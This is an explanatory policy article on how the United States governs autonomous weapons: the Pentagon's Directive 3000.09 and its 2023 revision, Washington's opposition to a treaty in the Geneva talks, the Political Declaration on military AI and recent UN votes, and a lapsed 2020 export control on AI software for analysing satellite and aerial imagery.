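# The United States' preference for national policy, declarations and export controls over an autonomous weapons treaty

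## What an autonomous weapon is and how the Pentagon's directive governs it

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that picks its own targets and attacks them after someone switches it on. Governments have argued since 2014 over whether such weapons need new international law. By early 2023, more than 70 countries wanted a treaty to ban some of them and regulate the rest, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for one. The United States opposes such a treaty. It relies on the existing law of war and three instruments: a Pentagon policy, a voluntary declaration that other states may endorse, and licensing rules for exports. Of the three, only the Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, governs how the American military designs, tests and approves a weapon.

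### Definitions, law and forum

International forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Under the glossary of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which fire without waiting for permission but which a person can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable.

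A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may still handle tasks such as tracking and ranking targets, timing the shot and steering itself in at the end. Many homing missiles are semi-autonomous. Public debate uses looser terms, in which semi-autonomous weapons have a human "in the loop", supervised autonomous weapons have a human "on the loop", and other autonomous weapons leave the human "out of the loop".

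Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how a military intends to use it as well as on what the hardware can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can recognize and track targets on its own. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort, so its users operate it as a semi-autonomous weapon. By contrast, Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s and hunts radar emitters, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of autonomous. Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, can reportedly use AI to choose and attack targets without an operator.

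International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all of these weapons as it does to a rifle. Three of its duties are central to the debate. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects, never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians. Each duty requires a judgment about a particular place and time. Much of the disagreement is about when a person must make that judgment, whether at the moment of firing or earlier, when someone tests the weapon and decides to launch it.

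States have debated autonomous weapons mainly in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva. They began with informal talks in 2014 and set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. The CCW works by consensus, so any member, including the United States, can block a text.

### What the directive requires

The directive covers the design, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons throughout the Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025. It excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines, and munitions that an operator guides manually.

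The directive's central standard is that these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The glossary deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, no single level of judgment suits every context, and the right level can differ even between functions of one weapon. The standard concerns broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. On that reading, a commander who understands what a munition will attack and decides to release it over a certain area for a certain time may have exercised the judgment the directive requires.

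The directive also requires developers to verify and validate hardware and software (show that the system meets its specification and does the job intended), then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. If a weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that they can reprogram it quickly on new data, and the service that owns it must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that require new tests. The directive does not demand perfection, since its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission.

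Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon also needs a legal review when the military buys or modifies it. Lawyers check whether it complies with domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

The rules described so far resemble those for other weapons, but the directive also requires a senior review, which autonomous weapons must pass twice unless they are exempt. Before formal development, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, along with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

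In the first review, the three officials verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The second review requires evidence of the weapon's performance under realistic conditions, controls that trained operators readily understand, a monitoring regime, and a completed legal review.

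Neither review applies to early research. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. That phase includes laboratory work and field experiments. But a prototype that goes into operational use counts as fielded.

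Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, provided they engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
3. operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
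4. autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel; the 2012 text gave some electronic attack as an example.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause covers that review and its checklist. The human judgment standard, the testing rules and the general duty of legal review are set out elsewhere in the directive, so they would still apply.

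The directive bans no type of weapon. Horowitz said so in 2023, and the Congressional Research Service says the same, contradicting "a number of news reports". *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn 2023) traces this long-standing misreading to people inside the Pentagon and to others outside it, including Human Rights Watch, which had called the 2012 version a moratorium. The directive comes closest to a prohibition in its rule on time and area. As Scharre noted in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that has no limit on either.

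The directive does not require a human in the loop, though officials sometimes talk as though it did. In June 2026 one told the news site NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe American practice, but it is wrong about the text, because the senior review exists to approve weapons that select and engage targets with nobody in the loop.

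It is hard to tell how the review works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons, so outsiders can't judge whether the three signatories have ever rejected one.

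### Two weapons under the rules

A gun on a crewed warship that shoots down incoming missiles is an example of a supervised autonomous weapon. In automatic mode, its computer selects and fires at each missile without further input, faster than a sailor could approve the shots, while a sailor watches and can stop it. The gun needs no senior review because it falls under the second exemption: its targets are missiles, the attack is time-critical, and there are people aboard the ship. Somebody should still document why the exemption applies, and the gun still has to pass testing and legal review. The exemption would no longer cover the gun if the navy added a mode for firing on swimmers, or one that no operator could interrupt.

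A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. Suppose a crew launches one toward a stretch of road to destroy any armored vehicles it finds there, without anyone having selected the vehicles. The weapon would be semi-autonomous if "armored vehicles on that road" counted as a specific target group, but under the 2023 glossary it does not. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, while a general class of target or a particular model of tank does not. The munition is therefore autonomous, and the exemptions don't cover it because it is used to attack rather than defend and its force is lethal. It needs both senior reviews or a waiver, even if an operator can call it off. Once it is approved, the Pentagon may build it and use it in war.

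The same drone without the autonomous mode would need no senior review if it were sent against a tank formation that an operator had picked out. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a swarm is sent after a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time it arrives. It is unclear from the glossary whether the drones may then hunt the tanks down one by one.

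### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), already had the human judgment standard and the double review, and it differs from the later version mainly in details.

| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised defense of crewed sites and platforms | Exempt if the weapon is on the spot | Exempt also if the weapon is elsewhere on a network |
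| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose their radio link | Must not pick new targets | No such rule, but any autonomous mode removes the semi-autonomous exemption |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and area |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No explicit rule | New review if algorithms, missions, settings or targets differ substantially |
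| Waiver | Three officials ask; legal review excluded | Any one of four officials asks; no mention of legal review |
| AI ethics | No principles yet | Five principles apply |
| Advice on reviews | No standing body | Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group |

Under the five AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is the most concrete for a weapon because it includes being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The working group brings together the department's policy, engineering, legal and testing offices. It advises on whether a weapon needs senior review and supports the officials who decide, but has no vote.

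The new text has looser exemptions. Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, pointed out that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles does not require the attack to be sudden or overwhelming. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be described as "defending" it, and that the tanks such a drone may fire on tend to have people inside. The wider rule for networked defense also creates a risk that the weapon will keep firing if the link fails and no supervisor is on site.

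Pentagon officials played all this down. One called the revision "a clarification, not a major change" in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an article the Pentagon published. Kahn largely agreed. Human Rights Watch also found the basic policy little changed, but criticized it for leaving the human judgment standard undefined, keeping the waiver, and containing nothing that would slow the spread of the weapons. It also objected to several wording changes, and a Pentagon official responded to those objections at a briefing for campaign groups.

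The best known of these is the change from "shall", which normally marks an obligation, to "will". The official said the department's style guide required the change, and the guide does tell drafters not to use "shall". The 2012 text already used "will" for the core testing rule, so this objection seems weak. Human Rights Watch also feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" would cover only attacks on the wrong target and leave out other harm. The official replied that the new definition was meant to broaden the term, and it still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

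Two other complaints are stronger. The first is that the 2023 text replaced the 2012 promise that testing would "ensure" that weapons work as expected with a promise of "sufficient confidence", which Scharre also called a softer requirement. The second is that the drafters cut several references to "control", a word that American diplomats resist in Geneva and that treaty supporters want in law as "meaningful human control". The official explained that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment", and that dropping it kept the focus on judgment. That explanation is fair, but the edit leaves the policy entirely dependent on "judgment", which nobody has defined.

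### How firmly the directive binds

A directive is an order from the department's leadership to its own people. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the 2023 text, and the executive can replace it without a vote in Congress or the consent of any other government. Department rules require each directive to be updated, renewed or cancelled within ten years. Commanders would still be bound by the law of war however the directive was rewritten. The directive applies only within the department, so it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

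Congress has so far mainly imposed reporting requirements, which don't dictate what the policy must contain. By statute, the Pentagon must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and disclose any waiver.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum does not mention the human judgment standard. It calls for a directive that keeps up with AI, respects the chain of command and fits a wider policy of faster adoption, though that policy also calls for systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor and correct them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS,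 goes further and proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would broaden definitions written with missiles and drones in mind.

The deadline fell on September 3, but in early December 2026 the 2023 version still appeared to be the latest public text. Without waiting for a new one, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on September 30 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. Under an internal memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the command is to begin operating on October 1, 2027.

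The same year, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought over whether a supplier may set its own limits on use. In January Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented. Anthropic's terms would have ruled out a use that the directive allows after review. NSPM-11 supports the Pentagon's position. It tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and it bars vendors from having the power to disable a system that troops depend on.

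Unease about these moves helped produce the most serious attempt yet to put the directive into law. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a defense bill for fiscal 2027 that would write the existing review process into statute, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI or autonomy to decide on launching a nuclear weapon. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it is not meant to hold back the weapons themselves. The House committee's version is more limited and leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang judged the Senate text's final passage uncertain. The Senate bill's boldest provision would require that human operators be able to supervise these systems and to intervene or end an attack. Read strictly, it would make operator supervision mandatory for every autonomous weapon, whereas the directive treats it as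 one way to build them.

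## The American case for existing law and voluntary commitments

The directive governs only the American military. Throughout the Geneva talks, the United States has argued that the law of war already provides rules for other countries' weapons, and that states should work out how to apply those rules before negotiating new ones. It made this case most fully in a paper submitted to the UN Secretary-General in 2024, under President Biden. American delegates were still making most of the same arguments in March 2026, under President Trump.

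### The arguments against a treaty

Under the law of war, distinction, proportionality and precaution are duties of states, commanders and individual fighters. The Geneva expert group agreed in 2019 that machines have no such obligations. The United States therefore argues that a computer need not be able to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, because the commander has to do that before relying on it. The law of war does not forbid weapons that select their own targets, and armed forces have used some for decades, such as the Aegis and Patriot air defense systems.

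Even so, the United States accepts that a combatant may rely on an autonomous function only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful can depend on how well the function is likely to perform, what the alternatives are, and how urgent the situation is. A commander who sent a barely tested drone to hunt for fighters in a crowded market, despite having time to spare and a better weapon available, would probably be breaking existing law. If so, treaty supporters need to show which harmful uses the law permits, and the United States wants the Geneva group to look for such gaps before anyone drafts a treaty.

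American officials also predicted that negotiations would fail. In Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’*, an article from 2023, a State Department spokesman said that governments still had basic disagreements about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. He had a point, and it held up. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe long arguments in 2025 over whether the talks should cover only "lethal" weapons, and whether a weapon must identify targets as well as select them to count as autonomous. But the United States was one of the few countries that insisted on keeping the word "lethal", so it is partly responsible for the disagreement. (It did give initial support to a compromise that would keep the word and clarify that weapons without lethal effects are not excluded.)

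Another objection is that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon, which is why the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. A rule that someone must approve each shot would slow down a gun that defends a warship against missiles. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani for the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war center, says a loitering munition over a city may need much more human input than a counter-drone system under heavy attack. A rule strict enough for the munition could cripple air defenses, and loosening it to avoid that might leave people in the city with little protection.

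American delegates also argue that fixed standards of control would handicap the forces that obey them against enemies who face no such limits. The positions of the main rivals, Russia and China, give little reason to dismiss this worry. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that a Russian diplomat said in 2023 that many delegations' priority was human control and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". China has proposed a definition that covers only indiscriminate, lethal systems that no human oversees and nobody can shut off, so it could sign a ban on them and give up very little.

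The most ambitious American argument is the humanitarian one, that a treaty could get civilians killed. A weapon that combines data from several sensors may be less likely to mistake a civilian car for a military one. If it can choose the exact point and angle of impact, it may need less force. Better information and uncrewed systems can also let a commander wait, watch and take more precautions before shooting. If restrictions delayed such weapons, militaries would go on using older, "dumb" ones. The United States also suggests that the law of war may encourage the use of autonomous weapons where they are more precise.

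The United States also argues that autonomous weapons can make escalation less likely. Shooting down incoming missiles gives leaders time to think before they respond, and losing an uncrewed aircraft puts less pressure on them to retaliate than losing a pilot. The American paper calls it premature to conclude that autonomous weapons cause escalation, since responsible states have deployed them for years without that result.

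These benefits are plausible, but the American paper explains how they might arise without giving casualty figures to show that they do. The long record of use comes largely from systems that defend against missiles and aircraft, usually with few civilians in the line of fire, so it is little evidence of how drones that hunt for vehicles on a road would perform. Even air defenses have failed, as in a 2003 incident, mentioned by Breaking Defense, in which one killed friendly pilots.

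The United States argues that autonomy does not change accountability. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do with any weapon, and individuals remain responsible for their own violations. A weapon that automatically logs its operation might make investigations easier. On this view, if a commander took every reasonable care and the weapon still hit a bus, the state would be responsible for any breach of the law, but the commander, having acted in good faith, probably would not be.

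### Why American delegates prefer "judgment" to "control"

The United States does not use the term "meaningful human control" in its own policies because it considers controlling a machine different from exercising judgment over the use of force. An operator who presses a button by reflex each time the computer recommends a strike has plenty of control but exercises hardly any judgment. Conversely, the US Air Force's ground collision avoidance system takes over when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground, then hands the controls back after the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control, but the aircraft does what the pilot would have wanted.

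The war in Gaza offers an example of reflexive human approval. According to the Lieber Institute article, Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets, and operators often spent only about twenty seconds on each before authorizing a strike. Lavender recommended targets but did not attack them, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Mako and Al-Thani count the episode against the American position because it suggests that, under a flexible standard of judgment, human review can become a formality when targets come fast enough. They recommend safeguards such as minimum review protocols. But the episode also supports the American distinction, since a rule requiring only that a human approve every strike would have changed nothing.

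Although the United States has at times refused the word "control", it consented to the expert group's 2023 report, which says that control is needed to uphold the law of war. Washington interprets this to mean that software can provide the control. In 2025 the chair's working draft used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states endorsed. This wording partly meets the objection about fixed thresholds, because the level of control depends on the context.

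The remaining disagreement was about legal status. As Bruun and colleagues report, Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that the law of war already implicitly requires human control and judgment. The United States called control and judgment useful guidance on how to comply with that law. Under Austria's view, using a weapon without such control is already illegal, while the American view allows a military to meet its obligations in some other way.

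In March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, or of judgment and control together, from a weapon's design through its use. The American delegation explicitly rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. This phrase describes how a person behaves, while "control" can also cover what the weapon lets a person do. Under the American wording, a commander could arguably launch a munition that nobody can call back, if the commander made the decision honestly and carefully given what they knew. A control standard would more likely prohibit that munition.

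### What Washington offered instead of a treaty

The United States has proposed or backed several alternatives to a treaty. It helped draft the eleven guiding principles that the Geneva group adopted by consensus in 2019. In them, the group affirmed that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans cannot transfer their responsibility to machines. It also agreed that states should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law, which is the American humanitarian argument in brief. The principles are not binding, and they do not specify how much human involvement a particular weapon needs.

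In December 2021, American diplomats in Geneva called for a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty. The following year, the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed a set of principles and good practices, meant to turn the Geneva group's earlier agreements into a guide for militaries. In 2023, the State Department urged treaty supporters to back this proposal, if only as an intermediate step.

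The most detailed proposal came that year, when the same six countries and Poland submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons. The articles look more like a treaty than anything else the United States has proposed on the subject, but it presents them as clarifications of existing law. They prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest, a two-tier structure that many treaty supporters favor.

The prohibitions are narrow. They bar states from designing autonomous weapons to target civilians or spread terror among them, to conduct attacks whose civilian harm would "invariably" be excessive, or to conduct attacks for which the commanders and operators would not be responsible. Because of the word "invariably", the second prohibition would not cover a weapon that caused excessive harm in half of its attacks, although a commander who expected such harm from a particular attack would have to call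 it off.

For other autonomous weapons, the articles set out how existing duties apply. Commanders must intend either to strike military objectives or to keep the enemy out of places that are themselves military objectives by operating the weapon inside them. They must also consider precautions such as choosing a time or place with fewer civilians, giving warnings, or monitoring the weapon. Much like the Pentagon's directive, the articles also call for states to provide understandable controls, training, guidance and suitable rules of engagement.

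Under the articles, a crew sending a loitering munition to destroy armored vehicles along a stretch of road would need to intend to hit military vehicles, estimate the risk to other traffic and perhaps wait until the road was quieter. The crew might also have to watch the drone, if feasible. But the American summary of the articles contains no general rule that a person must be able to stop the attack. So the articles would give militaries a common checklist without making them give up any weapon they can already lawfully use.

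### The Political Declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers every military use of AI, whereas the draft articles deal with weapons. Bonnie Jenkins, then an under secretary of state, presented the declaration in The Hague in February 2023. American officials argued that a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of the danger. For example, an intelligence program could misidentify a hospital as a military base, and a human would then fire the missile. A treaty limited to weapons that choose their own targets might not cover that program.

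The declaration adapts Pentagon policies, including Directive 3000.09 and the department's AI ethics principles, for other countries. The first version also called for "human control and involvement" in nuclear weapons decisions, so American officials were willing to use the word "control" in that context. The revised text of November 2023 dropped the passage.

Ten measures remain. Besides confirming that military AI must comply with international law, the declaration asks states to:

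- document how they build military AI, so that their own defense personnel can understand and audit it;
- define what each system is for, and test its safety, security and effectiveness for that purpose throughout its life;
- build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

More than 50 states, many of them American allies, had endorsed the declaration by May 2024, but China and Russia had not. An endorsing state is expected to carry out the measures, publish appropriate information about how it does so, and encourage others to join. It also gets access to a forum where governments share best practices, hold expert exchanges and help each other build skills. None of this is legally binding, and each state decides what information is appropriate to publish.

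Critics immediately attacked the declaration's lack of enforcement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "feeble". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it was useful for drawing attention to the risks, but he told Breaking Defense that any state, including the United States, could endorse the principles and then violate them "with impunity".

Supporters reply that the declaration can spread good practice while diplomats are still arguing over definitions. Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, defended it as a set of "building blocks" for applications already in use. A government can endorse it without ratifying a treaty, then ask another military how it tests its software. The approach does seem quick, since the declaration gained more than 50 endorsements in about 15 months, while the Geneva talks had been going for ten years. But endorsements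 are a poor measure of practice, because a state can sign without changing its tests. Klare's objection is somewhat weaker if the aim is to help willing militaries avoid accidents, since they don't need to be forced, but it still fully applies to states that would rather not comply.

### What changed after January 2025

Successive American administrations have opposed a binding treaty and demanded "appropriate levels of human judgment". In November 2026 the United States again opposed binding measures, as did Russia and Israel, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). After Trump returned to office in January 2025, Washington became less willing to support even non-binding commitments and discussions.

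Votes in the UN General Assembly show this most clearly. The assembly's resolutions on these subjects are recommendations, and its First Committee, which handles disarmament, considers them first.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | No |
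| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | No |
| AI in nuclear command, November 2025 (committee) | 115 | 8 | 44 | No |

Computer Weekly reported that the committee's five opponents in 2023 were Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger. In 2025 the United States joined Russia, Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea in voting against the assembly's text on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues say the likely causes of the American and Israeli shifts include the new administration, rising geopolitical tension and objections to the wording.

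The wording alone is not a convincing explanation. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) noted that the 2024 resolution created a new UN forum for discussing the weapons. The United States still voted for the resolution, which led to two days of consultations in New York, outside the consensus forum that Washington prefers. The 2025 resolution ordered no new meetings, but it did urge the Geneva group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations", which any administration opposed to a treaty might have disliked.

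In 2023 the State Department said that it was too early to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but that the Geneva group could "responsibly develop" one after laying the legal groundwork. The United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, which authorized three days of informal talks. The American delegation warned that the 2025 resolution could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). This objection was to international governance of AI itself, so legal groundwork would not resolve it.

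The nuclear vote is weaker evidence of a reversal, because the assembly had not voted on that subject before. The resolution urged nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of the use of nuclear weapons. The United States had proposed a similar passage in the first version of the Political Declaration, but the Biden administration removed it.

Other countries did not follow the American lead. In committee, support for the autonomous weapons resolution rose from 156 votes in 2025 to 163 the next time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

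In February 2026 the United States also declined to endorse a voluntary declaration at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in A Coruña, Spain. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, write that these summit documents typically contain common-sense commitments, such as using AI in line with the law of war. About sixty countries endorsed each of the two earlier documents, and the United States signed the 2024 one. This time only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed. China also declined, and both powers sent much smaller delegations than in 2024. The American refusal was not unusual, since most participants declined, but it is hard to reconcile with the old argument that voluntary commitments are the better way forward.

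The Pentagon's public language changed too. In September 2025 Hegseth promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", as Hiebert recounts, and in a January 2026 memo he called for eliminating bureaucratic barriers to the military's use of AI. Neither statement repealed the directive or altered the law of war. But the case for relying on existing law depends on other governments believing that the United States takes that law seriously, and talk of "tepid legality" gives them reason to doubt it.

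It is unclear how much work continues under the Political Declaration. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the summit process could take over some of the capacity building "previously done" under it, which implies that this work has stopped or at least slowed. They want middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, which have hosted the summits, to continue it without waiting for the United States.

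## Export controls on military AI: what the 2020 imagery software rule did

Export controls are legally enforceable, unlike the Political Declaration, and an exporter who ignores them can go to prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods, software and technical know-how that have both civilian and military uses. Most weapons come under separate State Department rules. In January 2020 BIS began requiring licenses for a type of AI software that learns to find objects in satellite and aerial images. Such software could help developers build target recognition for an autonomous weapon. But the rule was narrow, and it almost certainly lapsed in January 2023.

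### How an export control works

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List that gives each item a code, a technical description and a reason for control, such as regional stability. The reason determines which destinations require a license. Before shipping a listed item to one of those countries, or emailing it if it is software, a company must get a license from BIS or qualify for an exception. A foreign buyer may also need a license to pass the item on to a third country.

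Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose civil fines and bar an offender from exporting.

Items that the regulations cover but the list omits are classified as EAR99, the lowest level of control, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explained in *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020). Companies can usually export EAR99 items without a license, though not to embargoed countries or blacklisted buyers.

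Some controls depend on what the buyer plans to do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls* (2020) broadened "military end use" so that supporting the repair or maintenance of military equipment counts by itself. The bureau still only decides whether a sale may go ahead and doesn't regulate how an army fights.

### The temporary list

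In *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012), BIS created the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for sensitive technologies that do not yet have their own entry on the control list. The Y is a placeholder for the letter that marks the kind of item, so software goes under 0D521. Commerce can add an item if the Defense and State Departments agree that it offers a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control. Companies cannot appeal the classification.

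The control lasts for one year. BIS may extend it twice, for a year each time, but only if the United States has asked other governments to adopt the same control. The usual forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export lists for conventional arms and dual-use technology. To extend the control beyond three years, the Under Secretary who heads BIS must determine that the extension serves national security or foreign policy, and BIS must publish that decision. If BIS neither extends the control nor moves the item to a permanent entry, the item drops to EAR99 automatically.

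When BIS proposed the category in 2011, some commenters objected that a three-year maximum was too long. BIS replied that negotiations with other governments need that much time, which proved true for the imagery software.

### What the 2020 rule covered

The full text of the rule is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). It applied to software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model that is good at recognizing patterns in images. The training had to serve the automatic analysis of geospatial imagery and point clouds, which are sets of data points in a coordinate system, such as a laser scan of terrain. The software also had to do all of the following:

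1. give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive samples (the object of interest) and negative samples (other things);
2. reduce the variation between the positive samples by standardizing their scale, color and rotation;
3. train the network on both sets of samples to detect the object;
4. use the trained network to find the object in imagery, by matching its rotational pattern with the pattern in the positive samples.

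Rotation matters because a truck seen from above can point in any direction. If the software turns every sample truck to the same heading, the network has less variation to learn.

The 2020 rule covered, for example, a program that lets an analyst click on trucks in aerial photographs and laser scans. The program resizes the samples, evens out their colors and turns them to face the same way, then trains a network on them and finds more trucks by matching rotational patterns. An American company needed a license to sell this program to a French mapping firm, even if the firm only wanted to count delivery trucks, but could sell it to a Canadian firm without one.

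The rule covered one way of making target recognition software and left out most finished recognizers. A competitor's program could have the same interface and purpose but train its network on trucks facing in different directions, without standardizing their rotation. It would fail the second test, and probably the fourth, so it would fall outside the rule even if it found trucks just as well. A drone's recognition program that came already trained to spot tanks and couldn't be retrained by its user would also fall outside the rule, although other controls might apply to it.

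The license requirement applied to every country except Canada, allies included. The only exception was for exports by or to the US government. BIS reviewed applications case by case to determine whether an export could add to a country's military capabilities in a way that upset a region's military balance, contrary to American interests.

BIS justified the rule with the standard 0Y521 wording, which says that the software may provide a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy reasons justify control. It did not say which applied or describe any military use. It added only that immediate control was in the interests of national security.

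The rule mentions neither autonomous weapons nor human judgment over the use of force. Lawyers who explained it to clients treated it as a compliance matter. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* (2020) urged machine learning experts to tell BIS about the rule's definitions, its impact and the availability of similar software abroad. An article on JD Supra (2020), a legal commentary site, warned that foreign investors in companies making such software might need to seek a national security review. Reading the rule as governance of autonomous weapons therefore requires an inference from what the software can do, and BIS did not make that inference.

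### How the rule lapsed

The United States sent its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year, as required. But the pandemic kept the group from formally meeting in 2020, so BIS extended the control to January 2022 in *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). It extended the control again, to January 6, 2023, in *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), explaining that Wassenaar's limited deliberations in 2021 had left too little time to discuss the proposal. In this second notice, BIS also called the software an "emerging technology" and linked the control to the part of the 2018 law that requires Commerce to regulate such technologies.

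The pandemic is only a partial explanation, because Wassenaar members agreed on other new controls in 2021. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies* lists two semiconductor materials, a type of chip design software and a combustion technology among them. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), the group held its first plenary since 2019 on November 30 and December 1, 2022. The imagery control was due to expire five weeks later. The resulting American changes affected lasers, submersibles and gas turbine engines, among other goods, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Dual-Use Export Controls Updated* names no imagery software.

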